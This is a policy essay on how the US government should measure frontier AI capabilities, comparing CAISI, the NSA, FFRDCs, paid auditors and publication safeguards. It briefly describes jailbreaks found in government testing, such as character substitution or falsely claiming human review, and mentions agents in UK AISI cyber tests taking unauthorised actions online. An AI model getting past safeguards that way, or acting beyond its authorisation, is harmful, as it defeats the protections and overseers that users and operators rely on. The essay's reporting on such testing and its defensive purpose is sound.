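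Official forecasts may also change the events they describe. If an agency warns of an attack and banks repair their software, the attack may never come, and the warning will look like a mistake. Forecasts of what models can do are less affected by this than forecasts of harm, which is a good reason to give them the larger share of the question bank. The agency can still forecast what harm would occur if nobody took further precautions, but it could rarely check those forecasts.

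The forecasts could also move share prices, for example if the government estimated that one company was about to overtake another, and panel members who work for AI companies may know results that the public doesn't. The agency could reduce these problems by publishing at a fixed hour, asking about the frontier as a whole and making panel members declare their interests. It should also avoid running a prediction market. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried one for geopolitical events in 2003 and closed it the same year after an outcry about people betting on national security. Surveys avoid that controversy, and they were more accurate than markets in IARPA's tournament.

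## Which institution should do the measuring

Several kinds of organisation could run a measurement programme. In June 2026 President Trump assigned one part of the American work, the testing of AI cyber capabilities, to the Treasury and two security agencies, with CAISI's parent, NIST, only advising them.

### What to look for

Six questions help in comparing the candidates:

- Do its staff have the technical skill to get a model's best performance and to notice a broken test?
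- Does it have secret knowledge, such as which attacks foreign governments already use?
- Does it have the legal power to get a model that a developer would rather withhold?
- How far is it from the developers, in money and in staff?
- How far is it from officials who promote AI or buy it?
- Can it publish a result that embarrasses a company or a minister?

No institution is likely to do well on all six qualities, because some of them conflict. An agency that knows secret attack methods can publish less about its tests, and a regulator that can fine developers may get less voluntary help from them. Many of the most skilled people have worked for the companies they would be testing.

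### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The departments are the Treasury, Defense (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the cyber defence agency CISA).

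The process must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. Either way, the order gives none of the other officials a veto.

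Developers take part voluntarily. A company can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could offer only three, for example. If it offers the full 30 and those partners get the model two weeks before the public does, the government could have 44 days to prepare.

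The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Congress could still require them by law. Companies may feel less free to refuse than the text suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance.

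The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. It will not show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, persuade voters, speed up AI research or escape human control. It also will not show how far China lags in general ability, which the export official needs to know. The order doesn't take these subjects away from CAISI, so it can keep working on them.

Coverage may be incomplete even for cyber. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would focus on the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper software. That would leave out models such as Kimi K3, which has weak safeguards and is available for attackers to download. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the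 order provides no new money and leaves the resources for benchmarking unclear.

### Public bodies

| Arrangement | Can it compel access? | Who pays for it? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian standards body (CAISI) | No | Congress, through NIST | Its department |
| Intelligence agency (NSA) | Not under Order 14409 | Congress, through the defence budget | The agency and the White House, within secrecy rules |
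| Unit inside a ministry (UK AISI) | No | Its ministry | Its ministry |
| Regulator (EU AI Office) | Yes | The EU | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| FFRDC | Only if its sponsor can | The sponsoring agency | The sponsor, through the contract |
| Hub with outside groups | No | Public grants and other funders | Depends on each agreement |
| Private auditor | Only by contract | The developer | The developer, unless a law or contract says otherwise |

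A civilian standards body has the best record in general measurement. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) compares the work CAISI did under its former name, the AI Safety Institute, with NIST's tests of facial recognition. Since 2017 developers have voluntarily submitted their software to NIST, and buyers have used the results to compare products. The AI Safety Institute also published findings unfavorable to an American company, reporting in November 2024 that publicly known jailbreaks could get past the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

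Developers have benefited from CAISI's technical skill too. Rozen and Godoy, in *What we know about US stress tests*, report that its work with Anthropic showed a user could get past safeguards by substituting characters or claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. Anthropic fixed both faults. CAISI also worked with OpenAI to investigate flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems ChatGPT Agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites.

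CAISI's main weakness is that it depends on others' goodwill. Brookings called its predecessor a temporary agency and asked Congress to make it permanent by law, and OpenAI was still asking for that in June 2026. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI is not independent of industry influence because it works through voluntary agreements and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact". Being a point of contact does not prove bias, and the Sonnet report is evidence against it. But a company could withdraw from its agreement after an unfavorable report, and the department that houses CAISI also promotes American AI abroad.

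The strongest argument for having the NSA do the measuring is that it knows things CAISI does not. If a model finds a flaw in a common type of router, a civilian tester can record the success, but an intelligence agency may know whether a foreign service already uses that flaw and whether American networks can detect the attack. Semafor also argues that early knowledge of offensive capabilities is valuable to the government and worth keeping private.

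But the NSA has a stake in using the models. Three days after Order 14409, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security bodies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum also directs the NSA's AI Security Center to work with companies on securing data centres. The agency would be judging products that it wants to use, made by companies it is helping to protect. Because it spies on foreign networks, it may also prefer that some flaws remain unrepaired. And if it gathers sensitive details about many companies' models in one place, hackers will have another reason to break in.

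Britain has tried a third arrangement. UK AISI belongs to the science ministry but works more like a start-up, with technical staff who build their own tools and move quickly between subjects. The best argument for it is its output in about two years, which includes dozens of evaluations and the Inspect software that CAISI also uses. It also covers persuasion and loss of control, which the American order leaves out. Its main weakness is that it has no legal right of access to models. Its speed may also be a drawback, as the unauthorised actions of agents in its July 2026 cyber tests suggest.

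The EU's AI Office is the only one of the four that can compel access. But this power is for enforcing the AI Act, so the Office probably could not use it to rank every leading model each quarter for a trade ministry. The law can also change. In September 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* compared OpenAI's proposals with European rules that Brussels had just agreed to "thin out".

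### Federally funded centres and shared hubs

A *federally funded research and development center* (FFRDC) is a private organisation, often part of a university or nonprofit, that works for a government sponsor under limits on outside work. One example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor an FFRDC for AI, called the National AI Laboratory. The laboratory could avoid federal hiring rules and pay limits. It would do both long-term research on measurement and urgent evaluations, and its researchers could publish.

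That combination is the best argument for an FFRDC. A laboratory with a long contract can spend three years studying why benchmark scores fail to predict performance at work. An agency that has to respond to a new crisis every month would struggle to do that. In an expert study that the federation cites, the most effective sponsors set the research objectives and let the laboratory choose the methods.

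An FFRDC can't replace CAISI. Federal rules require a sponsor to have enough expertise to evaluate its centre's work, so Commerce would need its own specialists even if the centre did most of the testing. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that CAISI could supervise the centre, and lists problems at existing ones, including mission creep and agencies that renew contracts without properly considering alternatives. The Energy Department increased oversight of its centres after concerns about management and then faced complaints of micromanagement.

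The main weakness of a new centre is delay. Recent centres took about 18 months to set up after they were first announced. Commerce's existing cybersecurity centre took 17 months from the first notice, in April 2013, to the contract award. At UK AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months (2^3.8). A new centre could still be worth having for the research, but it would be too late for decisions due next year.

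A shared hub like the one the ARC Prize Foundation recommends could start sooner because its partners already exist. The best argument for a hub is that it can combine different kinds of tests, such as a chemist's and a hacker's, and replace any that stop being useful. The foundation also wants the United States to shape AI standards in international bodies such as ISO, and sees benchmarks as the basis for those standards.

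DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISI, came out of such a partnership. According to FedScoop, it is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. But these partnerships leave the hub dependent on organisations with other clients and priorities. If a partner loses interest or accepts money from a developer, the hub may have to replace one of its tests at short notice.

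### Auditors paid by developers

Private auditors have a practical advantage over all the public bodies, because the company that hires them can let them inspect its records and systems without waiting for a new law or a government budget. They are central to the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would adopt internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to review the findings. The accord is voluntary, though it says it may "make sense to codify these steps" later.

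On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed dates for some of this. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and aim to hold the first board committee meetings. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against, and the companies appear to be writing those standards themselves.

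These audits would also test a company's internal controls rather than its models' capabilities. An auditor can report that a company's monitoring works as described, but an official could not learn from that report how far one country leads another in AI or whether a hospital's defences would stop an attack. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists monitoring of models' capabilities among the internal controls, so the companies would still do the measuring.

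The main weakness of auditors paid by the companies they audit is that they have a reason to avoid harsh reports if they want the contract again next year. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would weaken the link between a company and the evaluator it prefers. The paper is right about the incentive, but it goes too far when it says that safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or the vendors they choose, since CAISI and UK AISI have tested dozens of systems.

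State law could help by setting rules for auditors. OpenAI treats Illinois's SB 315, along with laws in California and New York, as a model for federal requirements that include independent assessment and auditing. In September it also endorsed two California bills that the legislature had already passed, as its policy chief writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). SB 813 would let the state designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. Rules like these make a paid auditor more credible, but officials would still need a public benchmark to compare different companies' models.

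### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, after the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* names the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

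The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, or until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and other dual-use applications;
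- "model control and accountability".

That list covers more than Order 14409 and could lead to a broader set of tests. Michael is also building a system for AI companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and other incidents. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the accord, but participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

By early December the Force had agreed dates with the accord's signatories but had announced no testing programme of its own. A separate Justice Department task force, described in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), works with Clayton to protect American AI from foreign governments, criminals and fraud, but it doesn't measure capabilities either.

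The Force could still affect who sets the standards. Daws (2026) says in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Such a body would have plenty of technical skill, but it would belong to the companies that have to meet its standards, so an outside tester would matter more.

The Force is better suited to coordinating testers than to doing the testing itself. Its chairman runs the intelligence services and another of its leaders is responsible for military research, so it is close to officials who want to use AI. Its officials have direct access to the president and could usefully make sure that CISA and the Treasury receive test results in time, which apparently did not happen with Claude Mythos Preview.

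### Should one agency write the test and judge the result?

Order 14409 lets the NSA help write the benchmark and gives its director the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) argues that this weakens the system's credibility because nobody outside it has the expertise to catch errors. Errors in FrontierMath went unnoticed for a long time, which supports that worry, since even fewer people could check a classified test.

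The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint existing FFRDCs as assessors. It suggests a MITRE centre, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on funding from the AI developers they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, a division of labour which the federation takes from FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services.

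It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to the most capable models. The order gives no criteria, so a regional bank that is turned away could not tell whether it had failed a security requirement or lacked political connections.

Using a separate assessor would add time and expense, however. The proposal acknowledges this but calls it manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. The proposal avoids the 18-month wait for a new centre, but each evaluation could still take longer. Suppose the NSA needs 12 days to test a model and the assessor needs another 12 to check the work. If a developer grants the full 30 days, only six remain for officials to warn banks and utilities. The assessor could save much of that time by checking the benchmark before any model arrives and then repeating only a sample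 of the runs.

The proposed assessors are also more independent of AI companies than of the government. The federation sees an advantage in their working relationships with the agencies that write the benchmark, and these do help with speed. But a laboratory may hesitate to criticise an agency that gives it work, and the NSA is part of the department that would appoint it. NIST could choose the assessor instead, or Congress could receive a copy of the assessor's findings.

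One agency can reasonably both write a test and interpret the scores when little depends on the result. CAISI wrote PortBench, runs it and interprets the scores. This arrangement is quick and keeps the questions secret. If a low score only prompts further research, an occasional outside review may be enough. An independent check matters more when a score determines who gets a model or whether a company wins a contract.

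Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would separate testing from enforcement in a different way. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that the group wants CAISI to develop mandatory requirements and a new office in the Commerce Department to enforce them. Developers that failed the review could not get government contracts. The rules would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The risk of losing contracts would give companies a strong reason to cooperate, and the separate enforcement office would let CAISI's scientists stay out of disputes over penalties. But both offices would answer to the same commerce secretary, who also promotes AI exports.

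### OpenAI's case for CAISI

The day after Trump signed the order, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which would instead make CAISI the federal government's main institution for frontier AI safety. CAISI would run mandatory evaluations of the most capable models as part of a framework that covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves.

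The proposal quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* would have CAISI "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations", without power to approve or block a release. Congress would authorise and fund the centre, and override state laws on the same frontier risks. Dean Ball, a commentator also quoted in the post, supports mainly unclassified testing by a civilian agency. He thinks the order's secret process is more likely to become a licensing system in practice, even though the order forbids one.

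The proposal is better than the order because it covers more subjects and makes testing compulsory. OpenAI also makes a good case for having the federal government do the work, since no state could fully match its expertise, resources and access. But one serious weakness of the plan is that CAISI can only recommend a remedy, even if it finds that a model is too dangerous to release. Thezvi expects that security officials would step in and companies would cooperate, but that would bring back the informal pressure Ball wants to avoid.

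OpenAI has a clear interest in this design. One federal framework would be easier to comply with than several state laws, and the evaluator could not block a release. OpenAI has also worked with CAISI since 2024 and knows what to expect. Mandatory tests would also bind rivals that might otherwise skip them to save time and money.

A stronger suspicion is that OpenAI wants a regulatory moat, meaning rules expensive enough to keep competitors out. Fortune (2026) raised this in August, when the company asked California to add requirements to SB 53, its AI safety law. The published proposals only partly fit that explanation. Lehane would apply the federal rules to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He also opposes using safety rules to restrict open-weight models, many of which compete with OpenAI on price.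 The details of a law would matter more than these assurances, especially the threshold at which the rules begin to apply to a growing competitor.

Congress could accept only part of the package, making evaluations by CAISI compulsory but leaving state laws in place until the centre has shown that it can do the work. OpenAI's support for mandatory testing would then be useful evidence that a leading developer finds such testing tolerable.

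### Dividing the work

Security agencies should probably run the secret tests, and a civilian body should run the general ones. The NSA can measure whether a model defeats real defences, while CAISI measures mathematics, software, science and the lag between countries. CAISI can also run unclassified cyber tests that allies and companies can check. A single agency doing all of this would have to either tell the public too little or protect dangerous details too weakly.

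CAISI would need the NSA's help choosing what to test. The NSA could, for example, recommend testing whether models can attack a certain type of industrial controller, without revealing which power stations use it. Some CAISI staff would need security clearances to discuss the NSA's reasons. The NSA, in turn, would need CAISI's experience in running models, because poor elicitation could make a dangerous model look harmless.

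The NSA and CAISI could check each other's results by testing the same dozen models on both the secret and the public cyber benchmarks. If the rankings agree, officials can use the public test as a rough guide between classified runs. If a new model does far better on the secret test than on the public one, CAISI's test may not cover an important skill. If it does far better on the public test, it may have trained on the public questions, or the NSA's set-up may have limited its performance.

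Each agency also needs to know which decisions depend on its results. Decisions on export licences should rest mainly on CAISI's comparison of countries, supplemented by classified evidence. Urgent advice to banks should draw on the NSA's tests, and CISA should be able to pass it on without the secret details. If CAISI and the NSA both produced a general ranking, each department could quote whichever suited it.

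The two agencies could share access to models more easily than they could share judgement. CAISI already has agreements with the main American developers, including provision for testing in classified settings, and the government could use these agreements to request a model once for both agencies. The developer would prepare a single version with reduced safeguards, and each agency could start its tests without waiting for the other to finish.

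## Publishing results and protecting the agency's independence

An agency can test models well and still leave the public, companies and allies uninformed if its superiors stop it from publishing. In 2026 the White House at least partly stopped CAISI from publishing, and also kept secret the framework under which it planned to test new models.

### How CAISI lost control of its publications

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes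 this to The Information, a technology news site, which cites a senior Commerce official.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the announcement soon disappeared from its website. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June, says that White House officials ordered it taken down while they finished Executive Order 14409, and that some officials linked Burns's removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

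The same story reported that Cairncross and other officials had imposed a much larger restriction by telling CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The story relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and others complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally and coordinate with other agencies.

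Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. His office published a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), four days later. Budd supported the National Security Agency's role in testing and asked only that CAISI work alongside the agency and publish its research "to the extent possible".

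White House control increased in the autumn. On 12 October CNA, citing The Information, said that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, described informal reporting to a White House office, which may be the same change. An informal arrangement is worrying because it leaves no public record of who can alter or delay a report.

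### What stopped and what continued

The halt was partial. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, a month after the Journal's story, and released a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with UK AISI the same month. NIST also launched its AI Technology Evaluation in July (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Scale AI's DualChem benchmark followed in October, and CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance in November.

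The Associated Press's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. The AP also dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, although Budd had written in June.

The evidence best fits a halt on model assessments from early June, with two exceptions in July and no return to regular publication by November. Both exceptions reflected poorly on Chinese developers, which the administration had reason to welcome. But CAISI's last major assessment before the halt, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, was also about a Chinese model, so two more do not prove that the White House was selecting results it liked. Nobody has published the instruction, so outsiders cannot tell whether it exempted foreign models or whether Cairncross approved each exception.

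The Journal's sources said the halt would last while officials implemented the executive order. The White House finished the main part of that work, the testing framework, at the start of August. If the halt was still in force in November, much of the original reason for it no longer applied.

### The secret testing framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. The next day, White House staff went through it with industry. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. Three sources told Axios that only participating companies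 would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US tests are voluntary and assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. But on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework's text.

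By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request it filed on 7 August, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The group asked for the text of the framework, its legal basis, the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that coordinates cyber defence using AI.

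In September the two sides reached an agreement, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October Cairncross's office withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The government's index of these records, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July.

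The government claims three exemptions for those seven pages. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 covers privileged material, including internal deliberations. Exemption 5 fits a finished framework poorly, because American courts have long held that agencies can't use it to hide rules they have adopted. The classification claim will be harder to defeat, because judges usually defer to officials on national security.

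### When secrecy helps

Some results would help an attacker. If an agency reports that a new model reliably breaks into one type of router, criminals learn which model to use and which equipment to attack, and the owners may need months to repair it.

Results about safeguards can also help criminals. In July, for example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would develop attacks when nobody stated a malicious purpose. Publishing that finding probably did little harm, because anyone can download the model and quickly discover the same thing, and a bank that read the report learned not to rely on those safeguards. Publication is riskier when attackers could not easily find the result themselves, as with unreleased models and tests based on secret intelligence.

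Confidentiality also encourages developers to share information, since a company that lends the government a model without safeguards, or reports an internal incident, will probably reveal less if every detail might become public. Anthropic fixed faults that CAISI had reported to it, and publishing them early would have given criminals time to exploit them. But these are reasons to delay publication, not to withhold details permanently. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and an AI agency could do the same with jailbreaks.

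A public threshold might also tempt developers to aim just below it. If a score of 60 percent triggered government review, a company would have a reason to present a model that scored 59 percent. Hiding the threshold from the public would not prevent this if the participating companies knew it.

In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson offers the broader defence that the government need not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it is unclassified. That may be true, but it is no reason to think publishing the framework would cause harm.

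### What publication adds

Publishing results lets outsiders find mistakes. Brand and Lambert could criticise CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation in detail only because CAISI had published a score for each benchmark and disclosed that it had estimated one of them. If CAISI had sent ministers a one-page classified summary, the ministers would have seen an eight-month lag without learning how much that estimate depended on three tests.

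Companies and other governments can also use the results. The letter from Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) cites CAISI's 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models, which described security weaknesses that businesses would want to know about before choosing a model. The Associated Press compares this to car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles and publish the data. Few hospitals could run their own tests of AI models, just as few car buyers could run their own crash tests.

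Secrecy makes it harder to show that the government treats companies equally. The Next Web argues that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day government preview create a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. "Gate" is a little strong for a voluntary process with no formal power to block a release. Still, a company that received an unfavourable decision would struggle to prove that a rival was given an easier test.

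These arguments favour publishing almost all the rules. Without revealing any test questions, the government could disclose the framework's legal basis, how it chooses trusted partners, and how a company can dispute a decision. It could also publish most scores for models already on sale. The case for secrecy is strongest for working attacks, unfixed flaws and the intelligence behind a test.

### A middle course

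UK AISI publishes results but keeps many of its test questions private. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives combined results without naming models. The institute also publishes results for named models, including the joint evaluation of Kimi K3 and the cyber scores of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It has even published an account of its own agents' unauthorised actions on the internet.

Combined figures hide a company's results only when enough companies contribute. Suppose an agency publishes an average score of 68 percent for three models from different developers. If two of the developers tell each other that their models scored 60 and 70, they can calculate that the third scored 74. For this reason, statistical offices routinely withhold figures based on very few firms. A graph of the best score over time hides even less, because a single model sets each new record and readers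 can often guess which one from the date.

Results that name the model are more useful to buyers, but UK AISI and its ministry can choose which models to name. A written rule would reduce suspicion about those choices. For example, the institute could name every tested model already on public sale and report on unreleased ones only in combined figures.

The United States could pair the classified benchmark with a public tier of tests. The classified tier would use flaws that attackers can still exploit, and the public tier would test similar skills on flaws that software makers have fixed. CAISI could publish each model's score on the public tier, with its margin of error and the settings used.

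Outsiders could then check whether the government's secret decisions were consistent. Suppose two models both score 55 percent on the public tier, but the NSA decides that only one of them needs special treatment. The government would have to explain the difference or at least acknowledge that the decision rested on classified evidence. A low public score could also falsely reassure readers, since a model may do badly on old flaws and well on new ones. CAISI should therefore warn readers when the two tiers give conflicting results, even if it cannot explain why.

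### How statistical offices protect their figures

Governments have faced a similar problem with economic statistics. Unemployment figures can embarrass a president and move markets, so politicians have reasons to delay or soften them. Rules governing the release of these figures remove most opportunities to do so.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's Statistical Policy Directive No. 3 governs the main economic indicators. The agency responsible for an indicator publishes its release dates before the year begins. Its staff compile the figure by a documented method and restrict access until the release. The president's economic advisers see the figure shortly before the release, but officials outside the statistical agency may not comment in public until a set time after it. Agencies also explain their revisions, so readers can tell a routine correction from manipulation.

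Britain is stricter about early access. In 2017 the Office for National Statistics stopped showing ministers its figures before publication. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the office, answers to Parliament rather than to a minister.

The American rules were tested on 1 August 2025, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, though the Senate had confirmed her in January 2024 for a four-year term. He claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

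The rules did protect the figures. The bureau had already published them when Trump attacked them, so he could not suppress them. Career staff compile the estimates, and the commissioner does not choose the numbers. The next report came out on schedule on 5 September and was worse, with 22,000 new jobs in August and a revision that turned June's small gain into a loss.

A dismissal can still do damage later, because a future commissioner might hesitate to adopt a better method that produced lower figures, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. CAISI was in a weaker position than the bureau because it had no published calendar. When officials told it to stop in June, it missed no scheduled date, and the public learned of the halt only because people talked to a newspaper.

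### Protecting a measurement agency

An AI agency would have to set its publication dates by model releases, which don't follow a monthly schedule. It could promise to publish an assessment of each model it tests 30 days after the model goes on sale. For a model released on 1 March, the developer and the security agencies might get a draft on 15 March and have until 25 March to correct errors or identify dangerous details. The agency would publish on 31 March and mark where it had removed any passages. Because the date was fixed in advance, Congress and the press would notice a delay and could ask the agency to explain it.

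A calendar deals with only some of the pressure on an agency:

| Source of pressure | What could go wrong | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Political superiors | They delay, soften or stop a report | Legal duty to publish, fixed-term head, release calendar |
| Developers | The agency avoids criticism for fear of losing access | Advance commitment to tests, the same publication terms for every company |
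| Contractors | They favour a client or publish selectively | Disclosure of owners, clients and funding, outside replication |
| Staff who move to industry | They go easy on a past or future employer | Recusal, limits on moving to a company they have tested |

A legal mandate would give CAISI some protection from political superiors. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill before Congress, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law. It says the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. But legal status alone would not have prevented the halt, because officials can tell a permanent agency to keep quiet too. The law would need to require publication, specify who may withhold a passage and for what reasons, and make that person notify Congress.

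A fixed term for the head is also worth having, although McEntarfer's dismissal shows that it does not always prevent removal. Requiring the president to send Congress written reasons before removing someone would help more. The White House might still have removed Burns after four days, but it would have had to defend the decision openly. The duty to publish by a known date seems the most valuable of these safeguards, since it can work even when the head loses the job.

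Developers have a different kind of influence, because they can withdraw from their agreements with CAISI. The centre could publish those agreements and use the same terms for every developer. Each developer could correct factual errors and request a delay for security reasons, but could not veto publication. CAISI could also list which models it had tested and which companies had refused testing, so that a developer could not avoid a bad result unnoticed.

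If the agency commits to a test suite in advance, developers and politicians cannot easily press it to drop an inconvenient test later. The agency can prove its commitment without revealing the questions by publishing a cryptographic hash of the question file before testing. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and changing even one word of the file would produce a different code. An auditor with permission to see the questions can later recompute the hash and confirm that the agency used the tests it had promised.

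Contractors can influence what the public hears as well as which tests exist. Scale published DualChem's results itself and briefed FedScoop beforehand, when CAISI was publishing few assessments of its own. There is no sign that Scale distorted the results, despite Meta's large stake in the company. But a contractor should have to disclose its owners and clients and publish every model's result, including those its clients dislike. The agency could also pay another laboratory to repeat a sample of the tests.

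Conflicts of interest among staff are hard to avoid when few people outside AI companies have the right skills. Kratsios told Congress that he wants to recruit experts for "tours of duty", and many will presumably come from AI companies and return afterwards. Federal ethics rules already generally keep employees out of matters that involve an employer they left within the past year. CAISI could add a waiting period before testers join a company whose models they have assessed. Such rules can leave a small team short of testers. For example, if three of eight cyber testers had left OpenAI within the past year, only five could work on its next model.

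Recusal would also have been a more proportionate response to any worry about Burns's time at Anthropic. He could have stayed out of decisions about that company's models while running the rest of the centre.

Outside replication helps with all four kinds of pressure, because a distorted report is easier to expose when a second team has reproduced the underlying result. For closed models, which outsiders cannot download, the best partner is probably UK AISI, which has the skills and answers to a different government. When both institutes hold the results of a joint evaluation, as they did for Kimi K3, neither government can easily suppress them on its own. This protection is weakest for unreleased American models, since Washington showed in September that it could ask companies to withhold them from British testers.

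## Staff, money and computing power

Britain's testing institute has about six times as much money as CAISI had in 2026. UK AISI receives £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, and employs more than 100 technical staff. CAISI had about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that NIST could spend over two years. Congress had provided the same $10 million in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reports. That money now has to cover more work, because the 2026 spending deal also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*.

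Budgets are easier to compare as numbers of people. In May 2026 IFP estimated what CAISI would need, and put the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. That is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. IFP then adds 10 percent for other overheads, and further sums for contractors and computing. At those rates, each budget would pay for roughly this many people:

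| Budget | Amount | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | about $88 million | 190 |
| CAISI, 2026 | about $15 million | 33 |
| CAISI, White House request for 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's limited centre | $26 million | 57 |
| IFP's fully equipped centre | $84 million | 185 |

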